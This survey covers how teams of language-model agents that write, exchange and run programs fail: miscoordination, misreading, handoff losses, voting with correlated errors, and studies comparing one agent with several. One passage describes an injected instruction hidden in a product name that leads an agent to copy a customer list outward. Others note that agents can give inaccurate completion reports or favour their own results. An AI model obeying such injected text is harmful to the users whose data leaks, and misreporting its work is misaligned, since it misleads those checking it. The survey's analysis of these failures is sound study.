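# Failures in teams of language-model agents that write, exchange and run programs

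## How agents write, exchange and run programs, and where this can fail

A language model is a program that predicts the next words of a text from the words so far. It can write a computer program but cannot run one. An agent is a language model with a task, a memory of what it has done, and tools such as a file editor and a terminal (a window in which typed commands start other programs). Since 2023, developers have been combining agents into teams. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or a fixed program, splits a task, assigns the parts and gathers the results. The agents write programs for their parts and pass those programs, or their outputs, to one another. The pieces are then joined and run.

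Splitting a large job into smaller ones lets several agents work at once. But someone has to divide the job and combine the results, and a team can fail at either step even when every agent does its own part correctly. It is therefore unclear whether splitting a task makes it easier or only moves the difficulty to fitting the parts together.

### The loop inside one agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs. The software around the model combines the user's request and standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it writes a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls,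 until the model writes a final answer to the user.

The main product is often the code now on the user's machine, and that message is a separate report about it, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The cycle ends when the model writes such a report, even if the report is inaccurate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) express the same cycle in symbols in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which starts as the task description. The agent chooses an action by applying a decision rule π to that history, αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment E, here the computer, returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). Appending the action and observation to the old history gives the new one, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ).

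Apart from what its model learned in training, an agent knows only what is in its history, and each agent has its own history. If agent A finds out that a shop's till records prices in cents, agent B will know this only if the fact enters B's history, through a message or a file that B opens. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it grows past a set length. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) warns that each such summary loses some information, and that the losses include small requirements and prohibitions.

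### Patches, merges, interfaces and tests

A program is text, usually spread over many files. A patch is a set of edits to that text, such as replacing one line with three others. When two agents have each made a patch to the same starting text, a merge applies both. Merging tools compare lines. If the two patches change the same lines in different ways, the tool stops and reports a conflict. Otherwise it produces a clean merge, but the merged program may still not work, because edits to different lines can be incompatible.

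An interface is the information one program needs to use another: names, inputs, data types, units and any rules of use. The computer enforces some of this. For example, a program that calls a function by the wrong name will usually stop with an error. Units mostly go unchecked, because a program that adds numbers treats 1250 the same way whether it stands for cents, euros or grams.

A test is a small program that runs another program on an input with a known answer and compares the output with that answer. Tests cover only the cases their author thought of. A verifier is whatever determines whether an output is acceptable, such as a set of tests, a proof checker, another model or a person.

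### Three ways to arrange a team

In one common arrangement, an orchestrator directs a set of workers. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the main agent in Codex keeps track of the requirements and decisions, while the workers explore code, run tests or read logs and send back summaries instead of raw output. Kim and colleagues call a team centralised when its workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator.

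The orchestrator can be a script instead of a model. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that start dozens or hundreds of agents, store their intermediate results and control what runs next. The model writes the script for the task at hand, so the plan is itself a program that can contain mistakes. A script can require a worker's answer to fit a given format, and the call fails if five attempts in a row do not fit. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it does not catch an amount given in cents instead of euros, since both are numbers.

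A second arrangement is the fixed pipeline of roles, in which the order of work is set before the task arrives. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own steps; a fixed pipeline is closer to a workflow. Two early systems used such pipelines. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran design, coding and testing in sequence. Two agents discussed each sub-task, and they passed on only the solutions they agreed on, so that the next phase would not be overloaded with earlier conversation. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) copied the structure of a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into file lists and interface definitions, a project manager assigns the work, an engineer writes the code and a tester tests it. These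 agents exchange structured documents because the system's designers expected free conversation to distort information as it passed from one agent to the next.

In the same year, *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general kit for building teams. In a simple team built with it, an assistant writes code, and a second agent runs the code and sends the result back as a message. Microsoft has since stopped adding features to the kit, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*, and presents its Agent Framework as the successor (Microsoft, 2026).

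In the third arrangement, agents work as peers on a shared codebase. Kim and colleagues call the pure form decentralised: every agent can message every other, and none is in charge. The teams described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* come close, though one agent acts as lead. Teammates take tasks from a shared list, a lock stops two of them from claiming the same task, and each has a mailbox for messages from the others. They all work on one copy of the code, so Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises users to give each teammate its own set of files. Outside these teams, Claude Code offers worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project. Agents in different worktrees cannot overwrite each other's edits, but any conflicts are only postponed until someone merges the copies.

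### Seven stages, and a shop's takings

The three arrangements differ in who decides what, but the work in each falls into the same seven stages. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Agents can hand off four kinds of thing: a specification (a description of what a program should do), a program, a message about a program, or a program's output.

| Stage | What happens | What goes on to the next stage |
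|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The orchestrator divides the task into sub-tasks | A specification for each agent |
| Writing | Each agent writes a program for its sub-task | A program, often with tests |
| Exchanging | Agents send each other their work | A program, a message about it, or its output |
| Reading | The receiving agent works out what has arrived | A program adjusted to suit, or a question for the sender |
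| Combining | The orchestrator or an agent joins the parts | One joined program |
| Checking | A verifier accepts or rejects the result | A message about the program: pass or fail, and why |
| Running | The program acts on real data | Output, and changes to files, accounts or machines |

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures more coarsely, by whether they arise before, during or after execution.

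An invented example shows how an error passes from one stage to the next. A shopkeeper asks a team of agents for a program to "report the shop's daily takings in euros".

The orchestrator splits the task between two agents. It tells agent A to export each day's sales from the till to a file, one amount per line, and agent B to add up the amounts in that file and print the total in euros. It mentions euros only to B, and neither specification gives the unit of the amounts in the file.

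*Writing.* Monday's sales are €12.50, €8.00 and €4.20. A's program writes them to a file in whole cents, as 1250, 800 and 420, which is a common way to avoid the small rounding errors computers make with fractions. A's test enters a sale of €12.50 and passes because the file contains 1250. B is working at the same time and has no file from A yet, so it tests its program on a made-up file with the lines 12.50, 8.00 and 4.20. This test also passes, because the total is 24.70.

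*Exchanging.* A sends B its program, a sample of the file, and a message: the export is finished, there is one amount per line, and the tests pass. All of this is true. (Agents can also agree on a fixed format for what they send and write code to handle it, but a format leaves the same gap if nobody puts the unit in it.)

*Reading.* B opens the sample and finds one number per line, as its program requires. B reads 1250 as 1,250 euros and replies that the file is fine.

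*Combining.* The orchestrator puts the two programs in one project and adds a line that runs them in order. The programs are in different files, so they merge without conflicts.

The verifier runs A's tests and B's tests, and all of them pass. But no test runs the two programs together on a day whose correct total is known.

*Running.* On Monday evening the program reports takings of €2,470.00 and emails the figure to the bookkeeper. The true total is €24.70.

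The error arose when the task was split, because the interface did not specify a unit. A chose cents and B assumed euros, and each met the specification it had. The mistake could have been caught at three later stages. A could have named the unit when it sent the file. B could have questioned, when it read the file, why a small shop was selling something for 1,250 euros. A test of the joined program could have fed in the three sales and checked that the result was 24.70. This test is the most dependable of the three checks because it works even if nobody suspects a problem with units. The mistake caused no harm until the program ran, six stages later, and the program then gave no sign of trouble.

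The stages usually repeat. When a check fails, an agent revises the program, and when a program runs, an agent reads whatever it prints. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* explains that an agent needs facts from its environment at each step, such as the result of running code, to judge its progress. The engineer in MetaGPT runs its tests and repairs the code until the tests pass or it has retried three times. A Claude Code script can repeat a check and a repair until no errors remain or two rounds in a row bring no progress.

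Loops of this kind can correct the shop's report or introduce a new error. Suppose a joined test shows a total a hundred times too high, and the orchestrator forwards the result to both agents. Agent A switches its export to euros, and agent B starts dividing by a hundred. Either change alone would have fixed the error, but together they make the next report give Monday's takings as 25 cents instead of 25 euros.

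### Miscoordination, misreading and unsafe execution

The double repair is a case of miscoordination, in which agents choose actions that are each reasonable but do not work together. A's original choice of cents and B's of euros was another case, since either unit would have worked if both agents had used it. More communication does not automatically help. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. In the shop, A and B exchanged several messages without settling the one point they needed to agree on.

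Misreading happens when an agent takes a message, program or result to mean something other than what it means. B did this when it opened the sample file and took 1250 to be an amount in euros. Misreading differs from miscoordination, which can happen without any message, as when two agents choose clashing units without communicating. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misreading. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand makes the substation fail again.

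Unsafe execution means running a program that does harm, by accident or because someone planted it. The shop's program did accidental harm when it sent a false figure to the bookkeeper, and it would have done more if it had also paid the day's takings into another account. Someone could cause harm deliberately by entering a product in the till whose name is an instruction to copy the customer list to an outside address. An agent that opens the export may mistake the name for an order, then write and run a program that carries it out. This misreading leads directly to unsafe execution, which can happen before the seventh stage because agents run code while they are still writing and checking it.

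The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers the terminal tool that comes with Codex, but tools that users connect from elsewhere have to supply their own safeguards. How bad a failure is depends on what the program can reach. Reid and colleagues therefore separate a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system fails, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. For example, if a program calculates a total a hundred times too high, the failure mode is the same whether it prints the total or pays it out, but the consequences are worse if it pays it out.

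### Does splitting remove difficulty or move it?

Developers who favour splitting work among agents point to the weaknesses of one long conversation. According to OpenAI's guide to subagents, logs and other clutter bury the useful information. Anthropic adds that a single agent on a long job may stop early (for example, after 35 of 50 items in a security review), drift from its original goal, or favour its own results when asked to judge them. Fresh agents with narrow jobs might avoid these problems, but splitting the work also brings what Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. Agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information that a single agent would keep in its history. Anthropic's guide to agent teams recommends a single session or subagents for sequential work, work on the same file, or work with many dependencies.

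To tell whether splitting a task removes difficulty or moves it, one has to identify the kind of failure that occurred. In a competence failure, an agent's program fails the tests of its own sub-task. In an integration failure, as in the shop example, each program passes its own tests but the combination fails. Joint success means that the combined program meets every requirement that any of the agents received. It can be compared with the single-agent baseline, the result when one agent gets all the requirements and does all the work. If splitting removes difficulty, joint success should rise above that baseline. If it moves difficulty, competence failures should become rarer and integration failures should take their place. A single agent could also mix up cents and euros, but it would have its own export program in its history when it wrote the code for the sum.

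Several kinds of evidence bear on how agent teams fail, and each supports different conclusions. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions for any agents that satisfy them, but not whether real agents do. A controlled comparison gives a team and a single agent the same tasks, tools and computing budget, so a reliable difference in results suggests that how the agents were arranged caused it, at least for those tasks and models. Labelled records of runs show what went wrong and how often in a given sample, but each label is a judgement about a trace (the full record of messages, tool calls, code and outputs), and a team's trace cannot show how one agent would have done alone. An experiment on one stage can establish a cause without showing how much it matters in ordinary work. Field reports from real projects can prove that a failure happens, but they rarely show how often,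 since few people write up runs that went well. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for conclusions that different methods support, and asking whether each method's results would carry over to other settings.

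## Mathematical models of splitting a task

A simple way to model a team is to multiply probabilities. Suppose that joint success requires three things: the orchestrator splits the task correctly, each agent gets its part right, and each join between two parts fits. If these events are independent of one another, then

chance of joint success = q × aⁿ × jᶜ

where q is the chance that the split is right, a is the chance that any one part is right, n is the number of parts, j is the chance that any one join fits, and c is the number of joins.

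In an invented example, one agent doing the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. When the task is split among four agents, each succeeds 95% of the time because a quarter of the task is much easier. The split is right 95% of the time, and each of the three joins between parts fits 90% of the time. The team then succeeds 0.95 × 0.95⁴ × 0.90³ ≈ 56% of the time, slightly less often than the single agent. If each join fits 98% of the time, the team succeeds about 73% of the time. The team matches the single agent when each join fits just under 92% of the time. Four parts in a row have three joins, but if every part has to fit every other part, there are six, and the team's success rate falls from 73% to 69%.

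The formula needs no further assumption if each factor is the chance of success given that everything before it went well. Measuring each factor separately and multiplying the results requires the factors to be independent. A bad split breaks this assumption because it damages both the parts and the joins. Agents that run on the same language model also break it because they tend to fail on the same tasks. If the four agents above always failed together, all four parts would be right 95% of the time, instead of the 81% that multiplication gives. Shared habits can also help a join, as when two agents both assume that amounts are in euros. Errors can also grow as agents build on each other's work, which Kim and colleagues measured in real teams.

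The chance of completing a task without an error falls quickly as the number of steps grows. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and through a million steps essentially never. The best-known case for splitting a task into many pieces starts from this same arithmetic, even though the arithmetic seems to count against splitting.

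### One step per agent, with a vote on each step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into single steps so that their system, MAKER, could correct errors at each step. Each agent carries out one step, given only the information that step requires, and returns an action and the resulting state of the task, which goes to the next agent. For every step, the system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are malformed or too long instead of repairing them, because in early trials these faults often came with wrong reasoning.

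Let p be the chance that one sampled answer to a step is right. Meyerson and colleagues take the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree, so that the right answer races a single rival. Each vote moves the right answer's lead up by one with probability p or down by one with probability 1 − p, and the race ends when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, an old problem in probability, and its solution gives the right answer's chance of winning as 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). If the task has s steps and each agent does m of them, there are s/m such races, and the team has to win them all:

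p_full = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

For a million steps with one step per agent and p = 0.99, the results are:

| Lead required, k | Chance that the vote gets a step wrong | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | effectively 0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Increasing the required vote lead k by one makes an error about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer at the same reliability. The required k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target success rate t, the required k is ln(t^(−m/s) − 1) / ln((1−p)/p), rounded up.

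If generating one step costs c, the expected cost of the whole task is roughly c·s·k / (p^(m−1)(2p−1)). With one step per agent, this cost grows in proportion to s ln s. At p = 0.99 and k = 4, a million steps take about 4.1 million calls to the language model. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent, m, because votes count as equal only if they match exactly, and two long answers rarely do. For a 95% chance of success on the same million steps, giving each agent 100 steps costs about twice as much as giving it one, and 1,000 steps costs about 17,000 times as much.

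In this formula, splitting a task does not itself make success more likely. With k fixed, a larger m slightly raises p_full because there are fewer races to win. Small steps help because agreement then takes less computation, which makes a high k practical. The formula also assumes that p stays constant however many steps one agent takes. Meyerson and colleagues expect p to fall as an agent's own earlier output accumulates in its context, which would strengthen the case for small steps.

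### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

The test problem for MAKER was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed completely with more.

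Each MAKER agent received the previous move, the position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move, and returned one move and the new position. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3, and completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error. The table gives only a 36% chance of this for k = 3 because it assumes that 1% of answers are wrong. The model's error rate for answers of normal length was closer to 0.1%, and by the formula k = 3 gives at least a 95% chance if the rate is below about 0.37%.

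Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model misread the position that the previous agent had passed on. It mistook the bottom of a peg for its top, and so moved disk 13 onto a peg with disk 2 on top. The vote corrected the error because most samples read the position correctly.

The experiment shows that unreliable agents can carry out a very long procedure reliably. However, the researchers gave the agents both the division into steps and the strategy, so q was 1 in the first formula, and this affects how far the result applies to teams that write programs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and claim success only for execution, which means following a plan, and not for insight, which means finding one. In a preliminary test of a more general version, agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem, voted on the proposals, solved the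 parts and combined them. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The researchers leave open whether some important problems have no usable division into small steps, or have one that is too hard to find.

It was also unusually easy to connect each step to the next. The positions of the 20 disks fit on one line and include everything that matters for the next move, and the agents voted on them along with the move. A half-written program can't be described so briefly and completely.

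Another objection is that a short program solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they use the puzzle only as a convenient way to study how long a chain of language-model steps can become, which is a fair answer for their question. But a team that can run code would write the short program and let the computer make the million moves. The team could still go wrong in the few steps of specifying, writing and joining the program, where no one has supplied the strategy.

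One could also object that real tasks tolerate a few mistakes. The paper's answer is that requiring zero errors exposes rare faults that a looser standard would hide, and that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any errors.

The voting requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. Suppose the right answer has probability p = 0.4 at one step and the wrong answers agree. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. Extra votes make failure more likely at such a step, and one such step is enough to ruin the task.

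### When the voters share their mistakes

Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, as most of MAKER's errors did. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding malformed answers reduced the number of these double errors.

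On tasks that call for judgement, errors coincide much more. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is right, whether a short program is correct, and whether an answer is true. They model each vote as the result of a factor common to all voters and a factor private to each. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the common factor. As a committee grows, the private factors average out and the common one remains. If one voter is right with probability p (above one half), the error rate of a majority vote approaches

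Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This limit is above zero whenever ρ is.

Repeated samples from one language model were nearly copies of each other, with a median correlation of 1.00. Models from different families had correlations of about 0.6 where Li and Hai could estimate them. At ρ = 0.6, an unlimited committee of voters that are each right 80% of the time still has an error rate of about 14%. If each voter is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.13%, which would mean more than a thousand errors over a million steps. MAKER could not have succeeded with errors this correlated.

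Different patterns of shared error can have the same average pairwise correlation, so the correlation alone does not determine exactly how much error will remain however many votes are taken. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate that with a 5.5% error rate and a pairwise correlation of 0.12, the error that no majority vote can remove can be anywhere from zero to 3.1%.

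*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) helps to explain why the puzzle and judgement tasks differ so much. On any given question, separate samples from one language model are independent. Their errors look correlated across questions because some questions are harder for the model than others. Adding votes therefore makes it more certain which answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 agents. On school mathematics problems, which most of the models had to answer before giving their reasons, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. At least one agent in a team of 30 was right 54.4% of the time, but the team's vote was right hardly more often than a single agent.

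They also convert correlation into an effective team size. A team of T agents whose correctness has correlation ρ carries as much information as T / (1 + (T−1)ρ) independent agents. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents carry less information than two independent agents.

In the Towers of Hanoi, most errors were occasional slips on steps the model could do. Errors caused by an ambiguous specification are more likely to recur across samples. If a language model takes 1250 to mean euros in the shop's file, ten samples are likely to do the same, and a vote will select the wrong reading. Tests can also miss an error if they contain the same mistake as the code.

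### What a handoff costs

MAKER repeats each step as well as splitting the task, and much of its reliability comes from the repetition. Anchan and Sen separate the effects of splitting and repetition. In their model, a single agent becomes more likely to fail at each step as its history grows (the attention tax). A team of fresh agents avoids this, but the note that one agent leaves for the next may omit something (the handoff tax). They measure both taxes as −ln(1 − failure rate), so that losses can be added instead of multiplying chances of success. When the failure rate is small, this measure is almost equal to it.

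Suppose the loss per step rises by λ for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the agent's history. Each step adds w tokens, a handoff note is v tokens long, and each handoff costs h. A chain of one-step agents beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λv) / (λw)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. With w = 400, v = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the threshold is 21.5, so a single agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a team should handle longer ones. On long tasks, each agent in the team should take about √(2h/(λw)) steps, which here is between four and five, rather than hand off after every transaction. MAKER could use one step per agent because its handoffs lost almost nothing.

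When λ is zero, no task is long enough to justify a handoff. According to Anchan and Sen, this explains why published theorems on agent teams seem to contradict each other. Each theorem is correct under its own assumptions, but those assumptions differ. The theorems that favour one agent assume that it uses a long history just as effectively as a short one. An opposing theorem, which finds that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer, assumes that the team gets extra independent attempts without penalty and makes no handoffs.

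In this model, the chance of finishing L steps is at most e^(−(L−1)h), however good the voting is, so a chain of a million steps requires a handoff loss h of around one in a million or less. Passing the complete state can keep the loss that low, but a summary in ordinary prose is unlikely to.

Anchan and Sen tested their model on ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They measured the two taxes, predicted that teams of five-step agents would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions, and then ran both at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The team did better each time, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. This is better evidence than a fit made afterwards, though it covers only one task and one language model. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they did not test whether a single agent does better on short ledgers.

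Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, reach a similar trade-off through information theory. If messages could be of any length, each agent could pass on its whole history, and a team could reproduce anything a single agent does. Any difference must therefore come from shortening the messages. They write the gain from one handoff as

H(M | m) − βΔ

Here M is the sender's history and m is the message. H(M | m) is the information in the history that the message leaves out, and Δ is the part of it that the next agent needed. The weight β is larger for more capable language models, which are less affected by clutter, so removing it helps them less. In 18 comparisons, teams did better when messages kept nearly everything relevant, and weaker language models benefited most. Yu and colleagues infer β from a model's general ability instead of measuring it separately,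 so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Findings that do not reach the top

In many teams, workers report to an orchestrator, which may itself report to another. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models such a team as a tree. The workers at the bottom gather N findings, such as facts, file contents or test results. Every agent above them receives b items, writes one summary and passes it up, and each item has a probability r(b) of being kept in the summary. The yield is the expected number of findings that reach the agent at the top, which writes the final answer.

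The reference point is r(b) = 1/b. An agent that receives ten items then keeps each with probability 1/10, and so passes on one item on average. Every tree then has a yield of exactly one finding, whatever its shape and however many findings the workers make. An arrangement can have a higher yield only if agents retain more than 1/b of what they receive.

He then assumes that retention falls as a power of the number of items, r(b) = C·b^(−δ), where C is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one. In an even tree with d levels of summary, b^d = N. A finding has to survive d summaries, so its chance of reaching the top is C^d·N^(−δ), and the yield is

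Y = C^d · N^(1−δ)

The number of findings and the number of levels affect the yield separately. Since C cannot exceed one, an extra level can only reduce the yield, and a single agent that reads everything does best. Giving agents narrower jobs does not make up for the loss from a long history, because the smaller losses at each level compound to the same total.

From records of agents doing online research, He estimates δ at 0.34 and C at 0.57. Workers that misunderstand their instructions cause a further loss. Using failure labels published by Cemri and colleagues, He puts the chance that an instruction is understood at 0.94. With 100 findings, these figures give a yield of about 12 for a single agent and about 6 for a team with two levels.

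The team does better on what He calls integrity, the chance that the top agent's history contains no error. A worker's history disappears when the worker finishes, but the top agent keeps its history, including any errors, until the end. If each item it reads has a chance ε of being wrong, integrity is (1−ε)^N for a single agent and (1−ε)^(N^(1/d)) for a tree with d levels. With 100 findings and an illustrative ε of 2%, this is 13% for the single agent and 82% for the two-level team. In He's model, the best depth is the one that maximizes yield times integrity. It is two levels in this example and stays small as tasks grow, reaching only seven with a trillion findings.

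The result on yield follows directly from the model's assumptions, but the result on integrity depends on the more doubtful assumption that a summary of ten findings has the same chance of being wrong as a single finding. If a worker copies a wrong finding into its summary, the error still reaches the top. In the extreme case where any wrong finding spoils the summary that contains it, the two-level team's chance of a clean history falls back to 13%, and splitting gains nothing. The advantage therefore depends on workers filtering out errors, which the model assumes and He did not measure. He acknowledges that treating any error as total failure is too harsh, and that C counts as losses even search results the agent had good reason to ignore.

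Splitting a task can also save money, because an agent's history is processed again at each step, which costs more as the history grows. According to He's calculations, two levels of agents deliver more findings than one agent at equal cost once a task involves more than about 400 findings. A typical session in He's records of Claude Code and Codex had 22 to 40 tool results, well below that point.

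Yield is also an imperfect measure for programming because it counts every finding equally, but the shop's program depended on one particular fact, the unit.

### Measuring how separable a task is

All these formulas take the number of joins and the overhead of each as given, but both depend on where the task is cut. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACONIC, a method for choosing the cuts. It applies to tasks that can be written as variables and constraints on their values. In the paper's example, an agent must schedule two meetings for the same person, and the time of one limits the possible times of the other.

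The method draws a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. It then groups the variables into overlapping sets, called bags, arranged as a tree. The variables in each constraint must all appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must be connected in the tree. If every bag has a solution, and the solutions of neighbouring bags agree on the variables they share, these solutions combine into one for the whole task.

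A task is easier to separate if its bags can be small. The standard measure is treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest bag when the variables are grouped to keep that bag as small as possible. Variables linked in a chain have a treewidth of 1, however long the chain is. If each of ten variables constrains all the others, they must all share one bag, and the treewidth is 9.

In the shop, the export program and the adding program share a variable, the unit of the amounts. A correct grouping would have put this variable in both agents' bags and required the agents to agree on its value.

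Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on logic puzzles by showing the agent only the constraints in the relevant bag. The share of puzzles solved rose from 49.3% to 58.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% with Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. On writing database queries, their approach reached 56.1% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for a method that explores several lines of reasoning. They note that ordinary software solves both kinds of task directly, and that many practical tasks are hard to describe completely as constraints because they are ambiguous or involve hidden information. The results support treewidth as a measure of difficulty for well-specified problems, but they do not provide a way to discover a constraint that nobody wrote down, such as the missing unit.

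Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, treat the steps of a run as points in a graph. They link a later step to an earlier one if removing the earlier step from the history would noticeably worsen the later decision. A bridge is a link whose removal splits the graph in two, which makes it a natural place for a handoff. They found fewer bridges in programming tasks than in research and everyday tasks. On a test of terminal tasks, a single agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 76.7%, while three general methods for splitting the work completed between 67.5% and 71.5%.

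Treewidth and bridges can lead to different conclusions about the same structure. Ten steps linked in a ring have no bridges, since cutting any one link leaves the ring in one piece, so by that measure the work should stay with one agent. But the ring's treewidth is only 2, close to that of a chain, which means the work divides easily, provided that each cut passes on two pieces of shared information instead of one. Bridges are also harder to use in practice because the full graph exists only after the work is done. An orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be, and Yuan and colleagues found that wrong guesses could leave agents waiting for information that never arrived.

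Links between parts can also help a team, because one part can serve as a check on another. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, model a task as many small claims, each either right or wrong, with checks that cover a few claims at a time. If a test of four functions passes, all four are taken to be correct. If it fails, the agents can identify the faulty function only when other checks have already shown that the remaining three are correct. As agents exchange results, each settled claim may help to settle others. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use methods from the theory of error-correcting codes to calculate what share of the claims stays unsettled when agents abstain, checks fail to run or messages go missing. Some small clusters of claims can stay unsettled however many rounds the agents take, but adding checks that link them to other claims can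 allow the agents to settle them.

The theory assumes that whenever a check gives a verdict, the verdict is correct. It therefore does not cover tests that pass on wrong code, as both agents' tests did in the shop.

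## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

A team of agents usually generates more text, makes more tool calls and reads more files than a single agent, so a higher score may come from this extra work rather than from how the agents divided it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) relays an argument by Ao and colleagues that most published comparisons cannot separate these explanations. Controlled comparisons try to separate them by giving the single agent and the team the same computing budget.

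### 260 configurations on six benchmarks

The main controlled comparison is by Kim and colleagues, who posted a preprint in December 2025 and later revised it. Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The main figures are the same in the published abstract and the revised preprint.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers. A hybrid team adds some direct messages between workers to this design. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. They ran all five arrangements with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring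 rule. They tested nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, which makes 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
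| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs done through a terminal | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

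The changes are relative, so +80.8% on Finance Agent means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The traces help explain the extremes. In Finance Agent, one worker studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed the others' results before starting. A single agent went through the same kinds of source one after another and covered them less thoroughly. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. The centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Part of the loss therefore came from a bad split, which a better orchestrator could have avoided by leaving the task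 whole. The independent team had no orchestrator to split the task badly, but each of its agents had fewer turns than the single agent, and nothing selected the best of their answers.

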